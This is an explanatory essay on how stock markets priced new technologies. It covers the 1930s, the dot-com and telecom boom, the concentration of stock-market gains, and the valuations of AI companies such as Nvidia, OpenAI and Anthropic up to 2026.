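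### Strong productivity, poor returns

Technology kept improving after the crash. The economic historian Alexander Field calls 1929 to 1941 the most technologically progressive period of its length in American history, in a passage quoted by Innovation Blog (2011). He estimates that productivity outside farming and government grew by about 2.3% a year in that period, compared with 2.0% in the 1920s. In 1937, 40% of the chemical company DuPont's sales came from products that had not existed before 1929. American companies founded at least 73 research laboratories a year between 1929 and 1936. *Crisis Innovation* documents that independent inventors filed fewer patents in places the Depression hit hard. But later inventors cited their work as often as before, and many independent inventors moved into companies.

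An investor who bought shares in large American companies at the end of 1929, after the crash, and held them until the end of 1941 would have lost roughly a tenth of the money after inflation, even with every dividend reinvested. Nicholas found that high-technology firms collected many influential patents during the recovery, but their shares did not significantly outperform those of low-technology firms for most of the 1930s.

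Productivity could rise in the 1930s while profits fell, because it measures how much a company produces with the workers and machines it uses, and many of both were idle. Unemployment reached about 25% in 1933. A factory that needs a fifth fewer workers per radio but sells half as many radios is more productive, yet has lost most of its profit. Higher taxes on profits and dividends further reduced what shareholders received. Investors in 1929 also could not buy some of the decade's most valuable companies, such as Polaroid and Hewlett-Packard, which did not yet exist.

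The Standard & Poor's index did not return to its September 1929 level until 1954, although shareholders who held on and reinvested their dividends broke even much earlier, helped by lower consumer prices. By the 1950s companies were achieving the growth that Sirkin later compared with the hopes of 1929. Investors in the boom may have had a fair idea of what electricity, chemistry and radio would eventually do for American business, but they did not allow for the decade in between when they priced stocks.

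## The dot-com boom and the telecom overbuild

The next American boom on the scale of the 1920s came in the late 1990s, when the internet spread from universities to homes and offices. Most young technology companies listed their shares on the Nasdaq exchange, so accounts of the period usually follow that exchange's main index.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite index | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | about 1,000 | The browser company Netscape sells shares to the public |
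| December 1996 | about 1,300 | Alan Greenspan, head of the Federal Reserve, asks about "irrational exuberance" |
| End of 1998 | 2,193 | Internet shares rising fast |
| 10 March 2000 | 5,049 | Peak |
| End of 2000 | 2,471 | Internet companies' gains gone |
| 9 October 2002 | 1,114 | Low point, 78% below the peak |
| 23 April 2015 | 5,056 | First close above the peak of 2000 |

After inflation, the index did not regain its peak until about 2018. Shares in companies that did business only on the internet swung the most. Ofek and Richardson, in *DotCom Mania*, found that these shares returned over 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000 and lost the whole gain by the end of 2000. At the peak, they accounted for 6% of the value of American public companies and a fifth of all trading. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, sorted Nasdaq companies by share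 price relative to sales and found that the boom and crash were mostly confined to the most expensive fifth.

### What Cisco's price required

Cisco Systems made the equipment that directs internet traffic, and in March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Its shares cost more than 200 times the previous year's earnings, according to Ren and Reinicke (2026), in *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* Suppose a buyer wanted 10% a year and expected the shares to sell for 25 times earnings a decade later, still a good price for a large company. Cisco paid no dividends at the time, so the whole return had to come from the share price. The required growth in earnings per share was therefore:

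200 × 1.10¹⁰ ÷ 25 ≈ 21 times, or 35% a year

Cisco's earnings per share rose 14% a year, from $0.36 in the 2000 financial year to $1.33 in 2010. Growth of 35% a year would instead have taken its annual profit to about $55 billion, with the same number of shares, more than the record $45 billion that Exxon Mobil earned in 2008. Cisco's shares, which had peaked at $80, sold for about $26 in March 2010, equivalent to $10 in 2000 at a 10% discount rate. The price did not pass its old peak until December 2025.

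Growth of 35% had not looked outlandish to people who knew Cisco's record. Its sales had grown by about 75% a year during the 1990s, from $70 million to $19 billion. Buyers in 2000 were allowing for a sharp slowdown, but not for one nearly sharp enough. (On the same assumptions, a share at 50 times earnings needs growth of 18% a year. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, cost a little less than that in January 2026.)

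Most internet companies had no earnings, so Ofek and Richardson calculated hypothetical ones by assuming the companies already had the profit margins of established businesses. According to Brunnermeier and Nagel's summary, even if investors had accepted no return for ten years, the whole industry's earnings would have had to grow by about 3,000% over the decade, or 41% a year, to justify its share prices.

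### The myth of traffic doubling every 100 days

Telecom companies had a more specific reason for optimism, a statistic about internet traffic. Until the end of 1994, an American government agency paid for the main internet backbone, the long-distance links that join smaller networks, and measured its traffic precisely. Private carriers then took over and did not publish their figures. According to CAIDA, a research group that studies internet traffic, the true growth rate took five years to emerge.

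Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, pieced together estimates for the missing years. American backbone traffic rose from 16 terabytes (trillion bytes) in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996, doubling roughly every 112 days. After that it doubled about once a year, as it had in the early 1990s, and reached 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes in December 2000. The popular claim that traffic doubled every 100 days was nearly right for 1995 and 1996, but people in the industry kept repeating it for years afterward.

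| Years from the start | Traffic if it doubles every 100 days (start = 1) | Traffic if it doubles every year (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 2 |
| 2 | 158 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,980 | 8 |
| 4 | 24,800 | 16 |
| 5 | 312,000 | 32 |

Coffman and Odlyzko used simple arithmetic to show that internet traffic could not have doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. At that rate, each of 150 million American users would by then have been receiving about 5 million bits a second, day and night, while most people's modems could receive 28,000 at most.

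The best-known source of the claim was UUNet, which ran the largest backbone and belonged to the telephone company WorldCom. In April 1998 a US Commerce Department report repeated UUNet's estimate, so people could then cite the government for it. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* describes how the claim reached investors. In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He offered this as proof that the supply of fibre could not keep up with demand in the next few years. If Crowe had been right, anyone who owned fibre would have made a fortune. In a talk that May, Mike O'Dell of UUNet predicted growth of a millionfold or more over the next five years.

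Investors could have found better figures. Coffman and Odlyzko had reported in October 1998 that traffic growth had slowed to a doubling each year, and by 2000 a study by the bank J. P. Morgan and the consultancy McKinsey had reached a similar figure. The carriers also contradicted each other. Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, said traffic was doubling each year, while WorldCom said it was growing tenfold. *Technology manias* (Odlyzko, 2008) lists this discrepancy among the warning signs. As in the railway mania, the sceptics had better figures but hardly affected prices.

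### How the carriers built too much

Digging a trench across a continent costs far more than the glass fibres laid in it, so a company that expects rapid growth should lay many more fibres than it needs at first. Several companies did this along similar routes in the United States, each counting on traffic that its rivals also expected to win. If five carriers expect total traffic to grow tenfold next year, and each builds enough capacity for a third of that total, together they can carry almost 17 times today's traffic. If traffic only doubles, they use 12% of their capacity.

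Better equipment made the surplus much larger. Engineers had learned to send many colours of laser light down one fibre, each carrying its own stream of data, a technique called wavelength-division multiplexing. The best commercial systems of 1996 used up to 16 colours at 2.5 billion bits a second each, or 40 billion in total. By 2000 the best used 80 or more at 10 billion each, or at least 800 billion. The capacity of a single fibre had therefore grown twentyfold in four years, about as much as traffic had, so on many routes carriers could have met the growth in demand by putting new equipment on the ends of their existing fibre.

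Coffman and Odlyzko's traffic estimate for December 2000 averages 60 to 110 billion bits a second for all American backbones combined. One pair of fibres with the latest equipment could have carried several times that much. Real networks need much more capacity than their average traffic, because traffic follows many routes and has busy hours, but the comparison gives an idea of how far supply exceeded demand.

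Many people in the industry believed that users would fill any new capacity as soon as it appeared. In 1998 the British academic network JANET doubled its link to the United States and said in a press release that afternoon usage had almost reached the new limit. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. Traffic on a Swiss academic network's link to the United States grew by 88% a year between 1996 and early 2001, while capacity grew by 165% a year. By the end of that period, traffic was about 20 times its starting level and capacity about 100 times.

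Even an accurate forecast of traffic would not have predicted revenue. American mobile phone companies took in about $49 billion in 2000 and carried around 1,500 terabytes a month. Internet providers carried at least 13 times as much traffic but took in less than $25 billion. People valued a short mobile call far more per byte than a web page.

Estimates from 2001 and 2002 put the share of American long-distance fibre in use at about 3% to 5%. These figures overstate the waste, because spare fibres cost little once the trench is open, but they do show that the surplus could last for years. If carriers were using 3% of their fibre and traffic doubled every year, they would need about five years to fill the rest, and longer if better equipment let each fibre carry more.

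Companies can build too much without being foolish. Barbarino and Jovanovic (2004), in *Shakeouts and Market Crashes*, show in a model that share prices can rise and then crash when nobody knows how large demand will turn out to be. Companies keep adding capacity and learn the limit of demand only when they exceed it. This describes many new industries fairly well, but it is a weak defence of the telecom companies, because part of what they were uncertain about was how fast traffic was already growing, which they could have measured and some of them had.

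### Bankruptcies and cheap bandwidth

Once carriers had built their networks, they cut prices towards their running costs, as American railroads had done in the 1870s. According to one industry series, the wholesale price of an internet connection fell by about 90% between 1998 and 2003.

Companies that had borrowed to build could not survive at these prices. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt, and an investor from Singapore later bought a majority of it for $250 million. Williams Communications and XO followed within months. WorldCom, which had hidden its falling profits by recording ordinary expenses as investments, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, the largest American bankruptcy up to that time. By then, telecom companies had lost about $2 trillion in market value and half a million jobs.

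The loss to society was much smaller than the loss of stock market value. Odlyzko estimates that the American telecom boom used about $150 billion of real investment, or 1.5% of a year's output. The British railway mania of the 1840s used 40%, assuming spending of £200 million, or roughly 30% using Odlyzko's later estimate of £160 million. About $100 billion of the telecom money went into long-distance fibre that Odlyzko considers wasted. European mobile companies paid about another $150 billion for radio licences in 2000, but that money went to governments, which benefited taxpayers. The dot-coms, such as online shops and other websites, used only $10 billion to $20 billion. Odlyzko calls them a roaring success for society because Yahoo alone was worth more than all the failures had cost.

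Firms that came out of bankruptcy owned networks with little debt, so they could sell capacity at lower prices than their founders had planned. Websites, video services and foreign call centres benefited. The bubble deserves only part of the credit, because better equipment would have made bandwidth much cheaper anyway.

### Evidence that share prices were wrong

As with 1929, estimates of the right price depended heavily on assumptions. In *The Costs of the Stock Market Bubble*, Baker (2000) estimated that the whole American market was overvalued by $8 trillion to $13 trillion, depending on future profit growth and the risk premium. Economists therefore looked for prices they could judge without forecasting how the internet would develop.

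The clearest case involved Palm, which made hand-held computers and belonged to 3Com, a profitable maker of network equipment. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold 5% of Palm to the public. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders within the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Since a 3Com share would still be worth at least zero after that, it had to be worth at least that many Palm shares beforehand. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so 3Com should have closed at $145 or more, but it closed at $81.81.

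In effect, investors valued the rest of 3Com at minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion, although it held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, report that the anomaly lasted for months, even though newspapers explained it the next day. They examined 18 similar sales from 1996 to 2000 and found six, all in technology, that clearly implied a negative value for the rest of the parent company.

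Sceptics did not push Palm's price down by short selling, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. So few Palm shares were in circulation that borrowing them was very expensive or impossible. Otherwise, anyone could have bought 3Com, sold Palm short, and waited for the two prices to come together. The shortage does not explain why anyone bought Palm directly when 3Com offered the same shares for less, along with a profitable business. The buyers spent over $2.5 billion, a tiny part of the market, so the case proves that some prices were absurd but does not show how many were.

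Investors also responded to company names. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), by Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, studied 95 companies that switched to internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares beat the market by about 74% in the ten days around the announcement, and the gain did not fade in the following months. Companies that did little or no business online gained as much as real internet firms. If investors had been responding to a new strategy signalled by the name, the companies with a real internet business should have gained more. Most of the companies were small, so the study is limited evidence about a giant like Cisco.

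Ofek and Richardson argue that limits on short selling affected internet shares in general. If sceptics can't sell short, the price reflects only the views of optimists. Short sellers had already borrowed a larger proportion of internet shares than of others, and lenders charged more for them. Option prices also supported the argument. A trader can copy a share by buying the right to purchase it at a set price, selling someone else the right to sell it at that price, and setting aside money to pay for it. In February 2000, even after trading costs, internet shares cost more than their copies in 36% of the cases tested, compared with 24% for other shares.

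The extra fee that short sellers paid to borrow internet shares averaged only about one percentage point a year, which would hardly deter someone who expected a share to fall by 80%. Ofek and Richardson treat the fee as a sign that shares were scarce rather than as the full cost of betting against them. The danger of betting too early was probably more important, because a share that triples before it collapses can ruin a short seller who was right about the collapse.

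The same economists link the crash to the end of lock-ups, the agreements that stop founders and early investors from selling for some months after a company goes public. Prices tended to fall when lock-ups expired. Before the crash of March 2000, a company's shares underperformed the internet index by as much as a third over the period around and after the expiry. The expiry dates were public, so a well-functioning market should have allowed for them in advance. By the summer of 2000, insiders were free to sell almost $300 billion of shares. The timing fits the economists' explanation, but a single crash is weak evidence, and unlocked shares had also been accumulating in late 1999 while prices rose.

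### Investors who knew better

Professional investors who were free to bet against the boom mostly joined it. Brunnermeier and Nagel examined the American shareholdings of 53 managers of hedge funds, private investment funds with few restrictions on what they can buy or sell short. At the peak, these managers had 31% of their share portfolios in expensive technology companies, compared with 21% for the market as a whole. The funds' returns moved with technology shares, so the funds were not offsetting these holdings with hidden short positions.

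The managers' trades in individual shares suggest that they had not been fooled like other investors. They typically owned 0.54% of a technology company one quarter before its shares peaked and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter, and they went on selling. Technology shares they held beat comparable ones by about 4.5% in the following quarter, while their other shares did no better than average. The data cover only twelve quarters, too few to rule out luck. Before the crash, the funds moved from technology shares that were about to fall into others that were still rising. They did not leave the sector, although some popular accounts say they did.

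Two fund managers illustrate the risk of being early. Julian Robertson refused to buy internet shares for his Tiger fund and sold nearly all its expensive technology holdings in 1999. Clients withdrew about a quarter of the money in one of Tiger's main funds in the last three months of that year, and Robertson announced Tiger's liquidation in March 2000, the month the market peaked. George Soros's firm also bet against the boom too soon, then reversed its position and raised its technology holdings from under 20% to about 60% in one quarter. It lost money in the crash but survived.

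Griffin, Harris, Shu and Topaloglu found that after the peak, institutions sold technology shares and individuals bought them faster than before. Some of the investors setting prices in 1999 therefore seem to have thought those prices were too high. Treating the prices as a forecast of the internet's future would have been misleading, because a fund manager can buy a share even if he thinks it is overpriced, in the hope of selling it to a more optimistic buyer next month.

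### Were the optimists only early?

DeLong and Magin (2006), in *A Short Note on the Size of the Dot-Com Bubble*, accept that there was a bubble but argue that it was short. Journalists often date its start to Netscape's share sale in 1995 or Greenspan's speech in December 1996. DeLong and Magin instead looked at when buyers of the Nasdaq index began to earn poor returns, measured up to late 2005. By their figures, only those who bought after April 1997 earned less than the normal real return on shares of 6.5% a year, and only those who bought from November 1998 lost money after inflation.

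Some of their returns look too high. They report 8.1% a year after inflation for someone who bought on the day of Greenspan's speech, but the index rose from about 1,300 to about 2,150 over that period, which gives between 3% and 4% even with dividends. By the 6.5% standard, prices were already too high in 1996, or even 1995. The November 1998 date does match the index, so most of the damage still came from about sixteen months of buying. Their case is also stronger over a longer holding period. An investor who bought on the day of the speech and held until the end of 2024 earned about 7% a year after inflation, excluding dividends, though a buyer at the peak earned only 3%.

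DeLong and Magin also note that the economy benefited from the technology. Productivity grew faster after 2000 than even enthusiasts had predicted, while the Nasdaq lost three quarters of its value. Much of the benefit went to companies that used computers well, such as Wal-Mart, and to their customers. DeLong and Magin assume that nobody in the 1990s could have known how hard it would be to turn good technology into lasting profits. That is too kind to investors, who had the examples of railways, electric lighting and radio.

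### Four tests

Investors plainly saw that the internet mattered, and they financed it years before most people used it.

Their timing was poor, though not hopeless. In 1999 the research firm Forrester forecast that Americans would spend $184 billion a year online by 2004. Official figures for online retail sales, which exclude most travel bookings, were about $70 billion in 2004 and passed $184 billion around 2011. At a discount rate of 12%, an investor who expects profits seven years too soon pays 2.2 times what they are worth. The Nasdaq's peak was 4.5 times its October 2002 level, so if the later price was right, a seven-year delay could explain about half of the fall on a log scale.

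Forecasts of online shopping were too high by a factor of two or three at the promised date and far too low for the decades after it. The traffic forecasts were much further off. O'Dell predicted millionfold growth by 2005, but twenty years after the talk, world traffic was still far below a million times the American traffic of 2000.

Choosing the companies was the hardest part. Investors in 2000 could buy shares in Amazon but not yet in Google, and many of the shares they preferred were in firms that soon failed or, like Cisco, grew far too slowly to justify their price. Investors could also earn a good return from a company that did badly. Netscape lost the browser market to Microsoft, but people who bought its shares at the end of their first day of trading earned about 35% a year after inflation until 1999, because AOL, an internet provider, bought the company with its own very expensive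 shares. Those who kept the AOL shares had lost most of the money by the summer of 2002.

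## How markets priced the firms that eventually won

Choosing companies was hard for investors in the internet boom, as it is in any decade, because a few companies produce nearly all of the stock market's gains. *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) compared American shares since 1926 with one-month Treasury bills, which are very safe loans to the government. Most shares earned less than the bills over their lifetimes, and the best 4% of companies accounted for the whole market's net gain.

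The enormous returns on the firms that eventually won are mostly not evidence that the market cannot spot winners, though a few of the prices are hard to defend. They look like evidence because investors who recognised those firms early would have paid high prices for them and earned ordinary returns.

### Where shareholders' gains came from

Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, has since extended the count to a century. His *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (2026) measures how much more money shareholders had by December 2025 than they would have had if they had held Treasury bills instead.

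| Group of firms | Number | Share of all firms | Gain or loss compared with Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that did worse than the bills | 17,197 | 59.1% | −$10.7 trillion |
| Firms whose gains just cancel those losses | 10,802 | 37.1% | +$10.7 trillion |
| The most successful firms | 1,082 | 3.7% | +$91.0 trillion |

About 41% of firms beat Treasury bills, so many firms outside the top 4% also created wealth. But the top 1,082 made about 90% of all gains before subtracting losses. Just 46 firms produced half of the net total, down from 89 in the count that ended in 2016, and Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon produced 21.4% of the net total. Other countries have the same pattern. *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, a summary of this research from the W. P. Carey School of Business, reports that 2.4% of firms worldwide made all the net gains between 1991 and 2020.

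Measuring gains in dollars favours companies that are already large. In percentage terms, the best-performing share over the hundred years was Altria, a tobacco company, which returned 16.5% a year and turned $1 into $4.4 million. The median American share lost 6.9% over its life, while the average gain was more than 30,000%.

Compounding produces much of this gap. Suppose a share either doubles or halves each year, with equal probability. The average gain is 25% a year, so after ten years the average share is worth about nine times its starting price. A typical share has doubled five times and halved five times, so its price is unchanged.

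### Why a fairly priced winner looks cheap

Suppose 100 companies list their shares at $1 each. One of them will be worth $1,000 a share in thirty years and the other 99 will fail, but nobody can tell in advance which one will succeed. Someone who buys one share of each pays $100 and ends up with $1,000, a return of about 8% a year. If investors require 8%, then $1 was the right price for every company, including the winner. Yet $1,000 discounted at 8% for thirty years is about $99, so anyone who looked only at the winner would think the market had undervalued it about a hundredfold.

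Prices can also be fair after a steep rise. If ninety of the companies have failed by year ten, each of the remaining ten has a one in ten chance of reaching $1,000, and its shares should sell for about $21. Nine of these ten will still fail, so most people who buy at that price will lose everything.

Measuring the return on all 100 companies avoids the mistake of looking only at the winner, but that return also depends on luck. If each company independently has a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance that none succeeds and a 26% chance that two or more do. Even investors who judged the odds perfectly would seem far too optimistic in the first case and far too pessimistic in the second.

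The example suggests a way to test real prices. If a share would be worthless were the firm to fail, its price divided by its hindsight value is the chance of success at which the price was fair. A share that sold for a hundredth of its hindsight value was fairly priced if the firm had a one in a hundred chance of success.

### Amazon, Google, Apple and Nvidia

These companies have paid out only a small part of what investors expect them to earn, so the table uses the share price at the end of 2025 in place of payments to shareholders. It discounts that price at 10% a year, about the average return on American shares over the century. All prices are adjusted for later share splits, and the figures leave out dividends.

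| Purchase | Price | Hindsight value | Hindsight value ÷ price | Yearly return to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first day of trading, May 1997 | $0.098 | $15 | 154 | 31% |
| Amazon, peak, December 1999 | $5.33 | $19 | 3.6 | 16% |
| Amazon, low, October 2001 | $0.30 | $23 | 77 | 32% |
| Google, first day, August 2004 | $2.51 | $41 | 16 | 25% |
| Apple, first day, December 1980 | $0.13 | $3.70 | 29 | 19% |
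| Apple, low, April 2003 | $0.23 | $31 | 133 | 36% |
| Nvidia, end of 2012 | $0.31 | $54 | 176 | 64% |
| Nvidia, end of 2022 | $14.61 | $140 | 9.6 | 134% |

Amazon's price in 1997 was fair if the company had a 1 in 154 chance of turning out as it did. Those were generous odds for an online bookshop that had never made a profit, since the five largest creators of wealth in Bessembinder's count came from a pool of 29,081 firms, or about 1 in 5,800. But buyers need not have imagined that outcome, because a moderately successful bookshop would also have been worth something.

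In December 1998, two analysts' estimates for Amazon's shares differed by a factor of eight. The shares cost $242 at the time. Henry Blodget of CIBC Oppenheimer predicted they would reach $400 within a year, while Jonathan Cohen of Merrill Lynch thought they were worth $50. Without adjusting for later splits, the price rose above Blodget's target to $640 in December 1999, then fell 94% to $36 in 2001, below Cohen's estimate. The hindsight value in December 1998 was about $2,100, so both estimates were much too low.

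Investors had reason to value Amazon low in 2001. In June 2000 Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, warned that the company could run out of cash within a year. Amazon had raised almost $700 million by selling bonds in Europe that February, a few weeks before the Nasdaq crash, and might have failed if it had waited. Its cloud computing business, which produced more than half of its operating profit in 2024, did not open until 2006.

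Amazon's peak price in 1999 is harder to justify. Buyers who held on earned 16% a year, but they probably overpaid and were lucky. The price was fair only if Amazon had a better than one in four chance of doing about as well as it did, or a very good chance of a smaller success.

Google listed in a more cautious market. Its bankers had planned to sell the shares at $108 to $135 but sold them at $85, and the shares closed at $100 on the first day (prices are not adjusted for later splits). The fund manager Whitney Tilson had written that buyers were virtually certain to be disappointed. By the test applied earlier to Cisco, a buyer at $100 needed Google's earnings per share to grow sevenfold in ten years, a third of the growth that Cisco's price had required in 2000. Google's earnings per share grew nearly thirtyfold over those ten years.

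Someone who bought Apple shares on their first day of trading in 1980 had earned less than 3% a year, before dividends, by April 2003. Apple was then worth about $4.8 billion and held about $4.5 billion in cash and short-term investments, so investors were paying almost nothing for the business, eighteen months after the launch of the iPod. They had some reason to, because Apple was barely profitable and sold only a few per cent of the world's personal computers. The iPhone was still four years away, and even after its launch its sales were hard to predict. Gene Munster of the bank Piper Jaffray, one of Apple's most optimistic analysts, forecast sales of 45 million iPhones in 2009. That was well above the 25 million or so that Apple sold that year, but far below the 231 million it sold in its 2015 financial year.

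Nvidia is the best evidence of a real miss. In 2012 researchers used two of its graphics chips to train AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the modern boom in AI, and over the next ten years the share price rose almost fiftyfold. Investors had clearly noticed. At the end of 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, the shares cost about 60 times the past year's earnings. Nvidia was by then a large, profitable company that was unlikely to become worthless. If its shares would have been worth $10 without an AI boom, the price of $14.61 was fair only if the chance of what followed was about 3.5%:

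(14.61 − 10) ÷ (140 − 10) ≈ 0.035

Analysts also underestimated Nvidia's growth. In May 2023 they expected its sales for the next quarter to be about $7.2 billion. Nvidia forecast $11 billion, and its shares rose by 24% in a day. Its annual sales grew from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130 billion two years later. Investors needed to foresee orders that began within months, for products Nvidia already sold, rather than decades of new businesses, as Amazon's buyers would have needed to in 1997.

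A 3.5% chance sounds too low for an event so close, but one case chosen because it succeeded cannot show whether it was. The size of the apparent error also depends on the date used to value Nvidia. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion in November 2026, down from about $4.5 trillion at the end of 2025. At the later valuation, the 2022 share price was about a seventh of its hindsight value, rather than a tenth.

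### Winners that nobody could buy

Share prices can reflect expectations only for companies whose shares are traded. In remarks posted by the W. P. Carey School of Business (2017), Bessembinder said that the best investments of the coming decades might be "companies that don't even exist now". Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was founded four years later, in 2021.

*The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) argues that a new technology can lower the stock market before raising it. Large companies tend to stick to their old methods, so investors mark down their shares when they expect a better technology. The firms that will replace them are still private or do not exist yet, so no share index includes them.

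Suppose all listed companies together earn $10 billion a year forever, which is worth $200 billion at a discount rate of 5%. Investors then learn that in fifteen years new firms will take over the whole business and earn $15 billion a year from it. The value of the listed companies immediately falls to $104 billion, while the new firms' future profits are worth $144 billion today. Total wealth has risen by almost a quarter, but the stock market has fallen by nearly half because the new firms aren't yet listed.

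Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that this happened in the United States in the 1970s. The value of American shares fell from more than 100% of GDP in 1972 to 45% in 1974 and stayed near that level for a decade. Hobijn and Jovanovic think investors had anticipated the information technology revolution by early 1973, little more than a year after Intel launched its first microprocessor. They add that takeovers did not effectively force sluggish companies to change until the mid-1980s.

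One of the economists, Jovanovic, lists the supporting evidence in *Technology and the Stock Market* (2000), a summary of this research. Share prices fell most in the industries that used information technology most heavily. Small companies, which had less invested in old methods, then outperformed the large ones in the Standard & Poor's 500 index by a factor of nearly four between 1974 and 1982. Households saved less even though the crash had made them poorer on paper, which would make sense if they expected higher incomes. When the market recovered, companies that had been trading in 1968 contributed less than a fifth of the rise in its value between 1981 and 1996. The rest came from companies that listed later, such as Microsoft, which listed in 1986.

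If this is right, investors foresaw the computer revolution about twenty years before American productivity accelerated, and their foresight led to a crash. The last piece of evidence is the most solid, but it shows only that newcomers eventually earned most of the gains, not that anyone expected this in 1973.

### Oil, inflation or computers?

Oil is the obvious rival explanation, because Arab producers announced their embargo in October 1973 and the steepest fall in share prices began that quarter. Jovanovic objects that oil was a small part of most companies' costs and that shares in oil-intensive industries fell no more than others. An oil shock should also have hurt current earnings more than future earnings, which would have raised share values relative to output.

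Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2007), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, argue that expensive energy lowered share prices by making old machinery obsolete. In their model, companies respond to higher energy prices by switching to more efficient equipment, which reduces the value of the equipment they already own. This lowers share values by 24%, almost half of the actual fall. They confirm that energy-intensive manufacturers were not hit hardest, but find that industries whose energy costs later fell most as a share of output had lost more value in 1973–74. The correlation is 0.28, so these later declines in energy costs explain only about 8% of the variation in losses between industries.

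Their paper also cites a direct test of the computer explanation. If new technology had been good enough to halve the value of existing capital, companies should have rushed to buy it. Investment doubles in Peralta-Alva's earlier model, but actual American investment showed no such increase.

Inflation may also have lowered share prices. It rose from about 3% in 1972 to 12% in 1974, and Franco Modigliani and Richard Cohn argued in 1979 that it had confused investors. A share that earns $5 a year after inflation is worth $100 at a real discount rate of 5%. With inflation at 6%, bonds yield about 11%. An investor who discounts the $5 at 11%, forgetting that profits will rise with prices, will pay only about $45. This mistake would also explain why shares stayed cheap through the 1970s and recovered when inflation fell in the 1980s.

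The dates also fit poorly with the computer explanation. Greenwood and Jovanovic place the market's decline in the late 1960s, before the microprocessor existed, while Hobijn and Jovanovic emphasise 1973, when the oil embargo offers a competing explanation. Investors could also already buy shares in some makers of the new technology. IBM was one of the largest listed companies in the country, and Intel had sold shares to the public in October 1971. Fear of computers may have contributed to the crash, but oil and inflation fit its timing better. The episode is therefore weak evidence of foresight, although the underlying mechanism does not depend on what happened in 1973.

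### AI companies that grew up in private

The leading AI developers reached far higher valuations before listing than any of the earlier winners. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced in February that the company was raising $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion, not counting the new money. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was considering delaying its stock market listing until 2027 to seek a $1 trillion valuation. If *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) is correct, it had passed that figure by November.

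Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. It raised about $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. The shares closed at $97.17, which ABC News says valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reports $1.3 trillion at the same closing price, so the two figures must be based on different share counts.

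Amazon was worth less than $450 million when it listed, under 0.02% of its value at the end of 2025, so anyone with a brokerage account could have shared in almost all of its growth. To multiply its offering price as many times as Amazon has, Anthropic would have to become worth dozens of times the world's annual output. Anthropic's founders, employees and private backers have already received the gains from its first trillion dollars in value. Bessembinder's totals begin when a company lists, so they will never include those gains.

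The public had some indirect exposure. Amazon supplied $50 billion of OpenAI's February funding, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank supplied $30 billion each. All three are publicly traded. Blockworks' *Friday Charts*, a newsletter that compares the present with the 1970s, points out that many other companies gaining from AI are listed too, from chipmakers to Caterpillar, whose generators power data centres. In April 2026, American shares were worth 215% of GDP. Gains at companies like these had more than offset losses at software firms threatened by AI. Greenwood and Jovanovic's effect may therefore be occurring in the software industry while the market as a whole rises.

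Newly listed companies do not immediately join every stock index. On the day Anthropic began trading, the S&P 500 included neither it nor SpaceX, which had listed in June and was worth about $1.95 trillion. An economist who used that index to judge what investors expected from AI would have left out more than $3 trillion of shares.

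## What investors in new technologies earned, and why

An investor who can't tell which firms will win can buy shares in the whole industry. Over the past century, this has sometimes earned a lot and sometimes almost nothing, and the importance of the technology is a poor predictor of the return.

### Railroads, technology shares and airlines

Railroads made up 63% of the value of the American stock market in 1900 and make up less than 1% now. Yet Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* reports that railroad shares beat the market over those 126 years, and also beat their newer competitors.

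Technology shares also did well, returning 14.1% a year over 29 years against 10.0% for the American market, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn’t equate with bubbles* (2026), a summary of the yearbook. At those rates, $1 grows to about $46 in technology shares and $16 in the market. Even people who bought technology shares in March 2000, at the peak of the dot-com boom, were ahead of the market by 2026.

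Airlines and cars changed daily life, but Ritter (2005) points out in *Economic growth and equity returns* that airline owners did not get rich, and neither did the owners of car companies after about 1970. The investor Warren Buffett, one of Ritter's sources, said in 1999 that American airlines had together made no money between the start of aviation and 1992. He also mentioned a list of some 2,000 makes of car, in an industry that by then had only three American companies left.

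Buying shares in one of the three did not guarantee a good return. Siegel and Schwartz (2006), in *Long-Term Returns on the Original S&P 500 Companies*, calculate that General Motors shares returned 8.3% a year between March 1957 and the end of 2003, while the Standard & Poor's 500 index returned 10.85%. Over that period, $1,000 grew to about $41,000 in General Motors and almost $125,000 in the index. Ford shares returned 11.6% a year.

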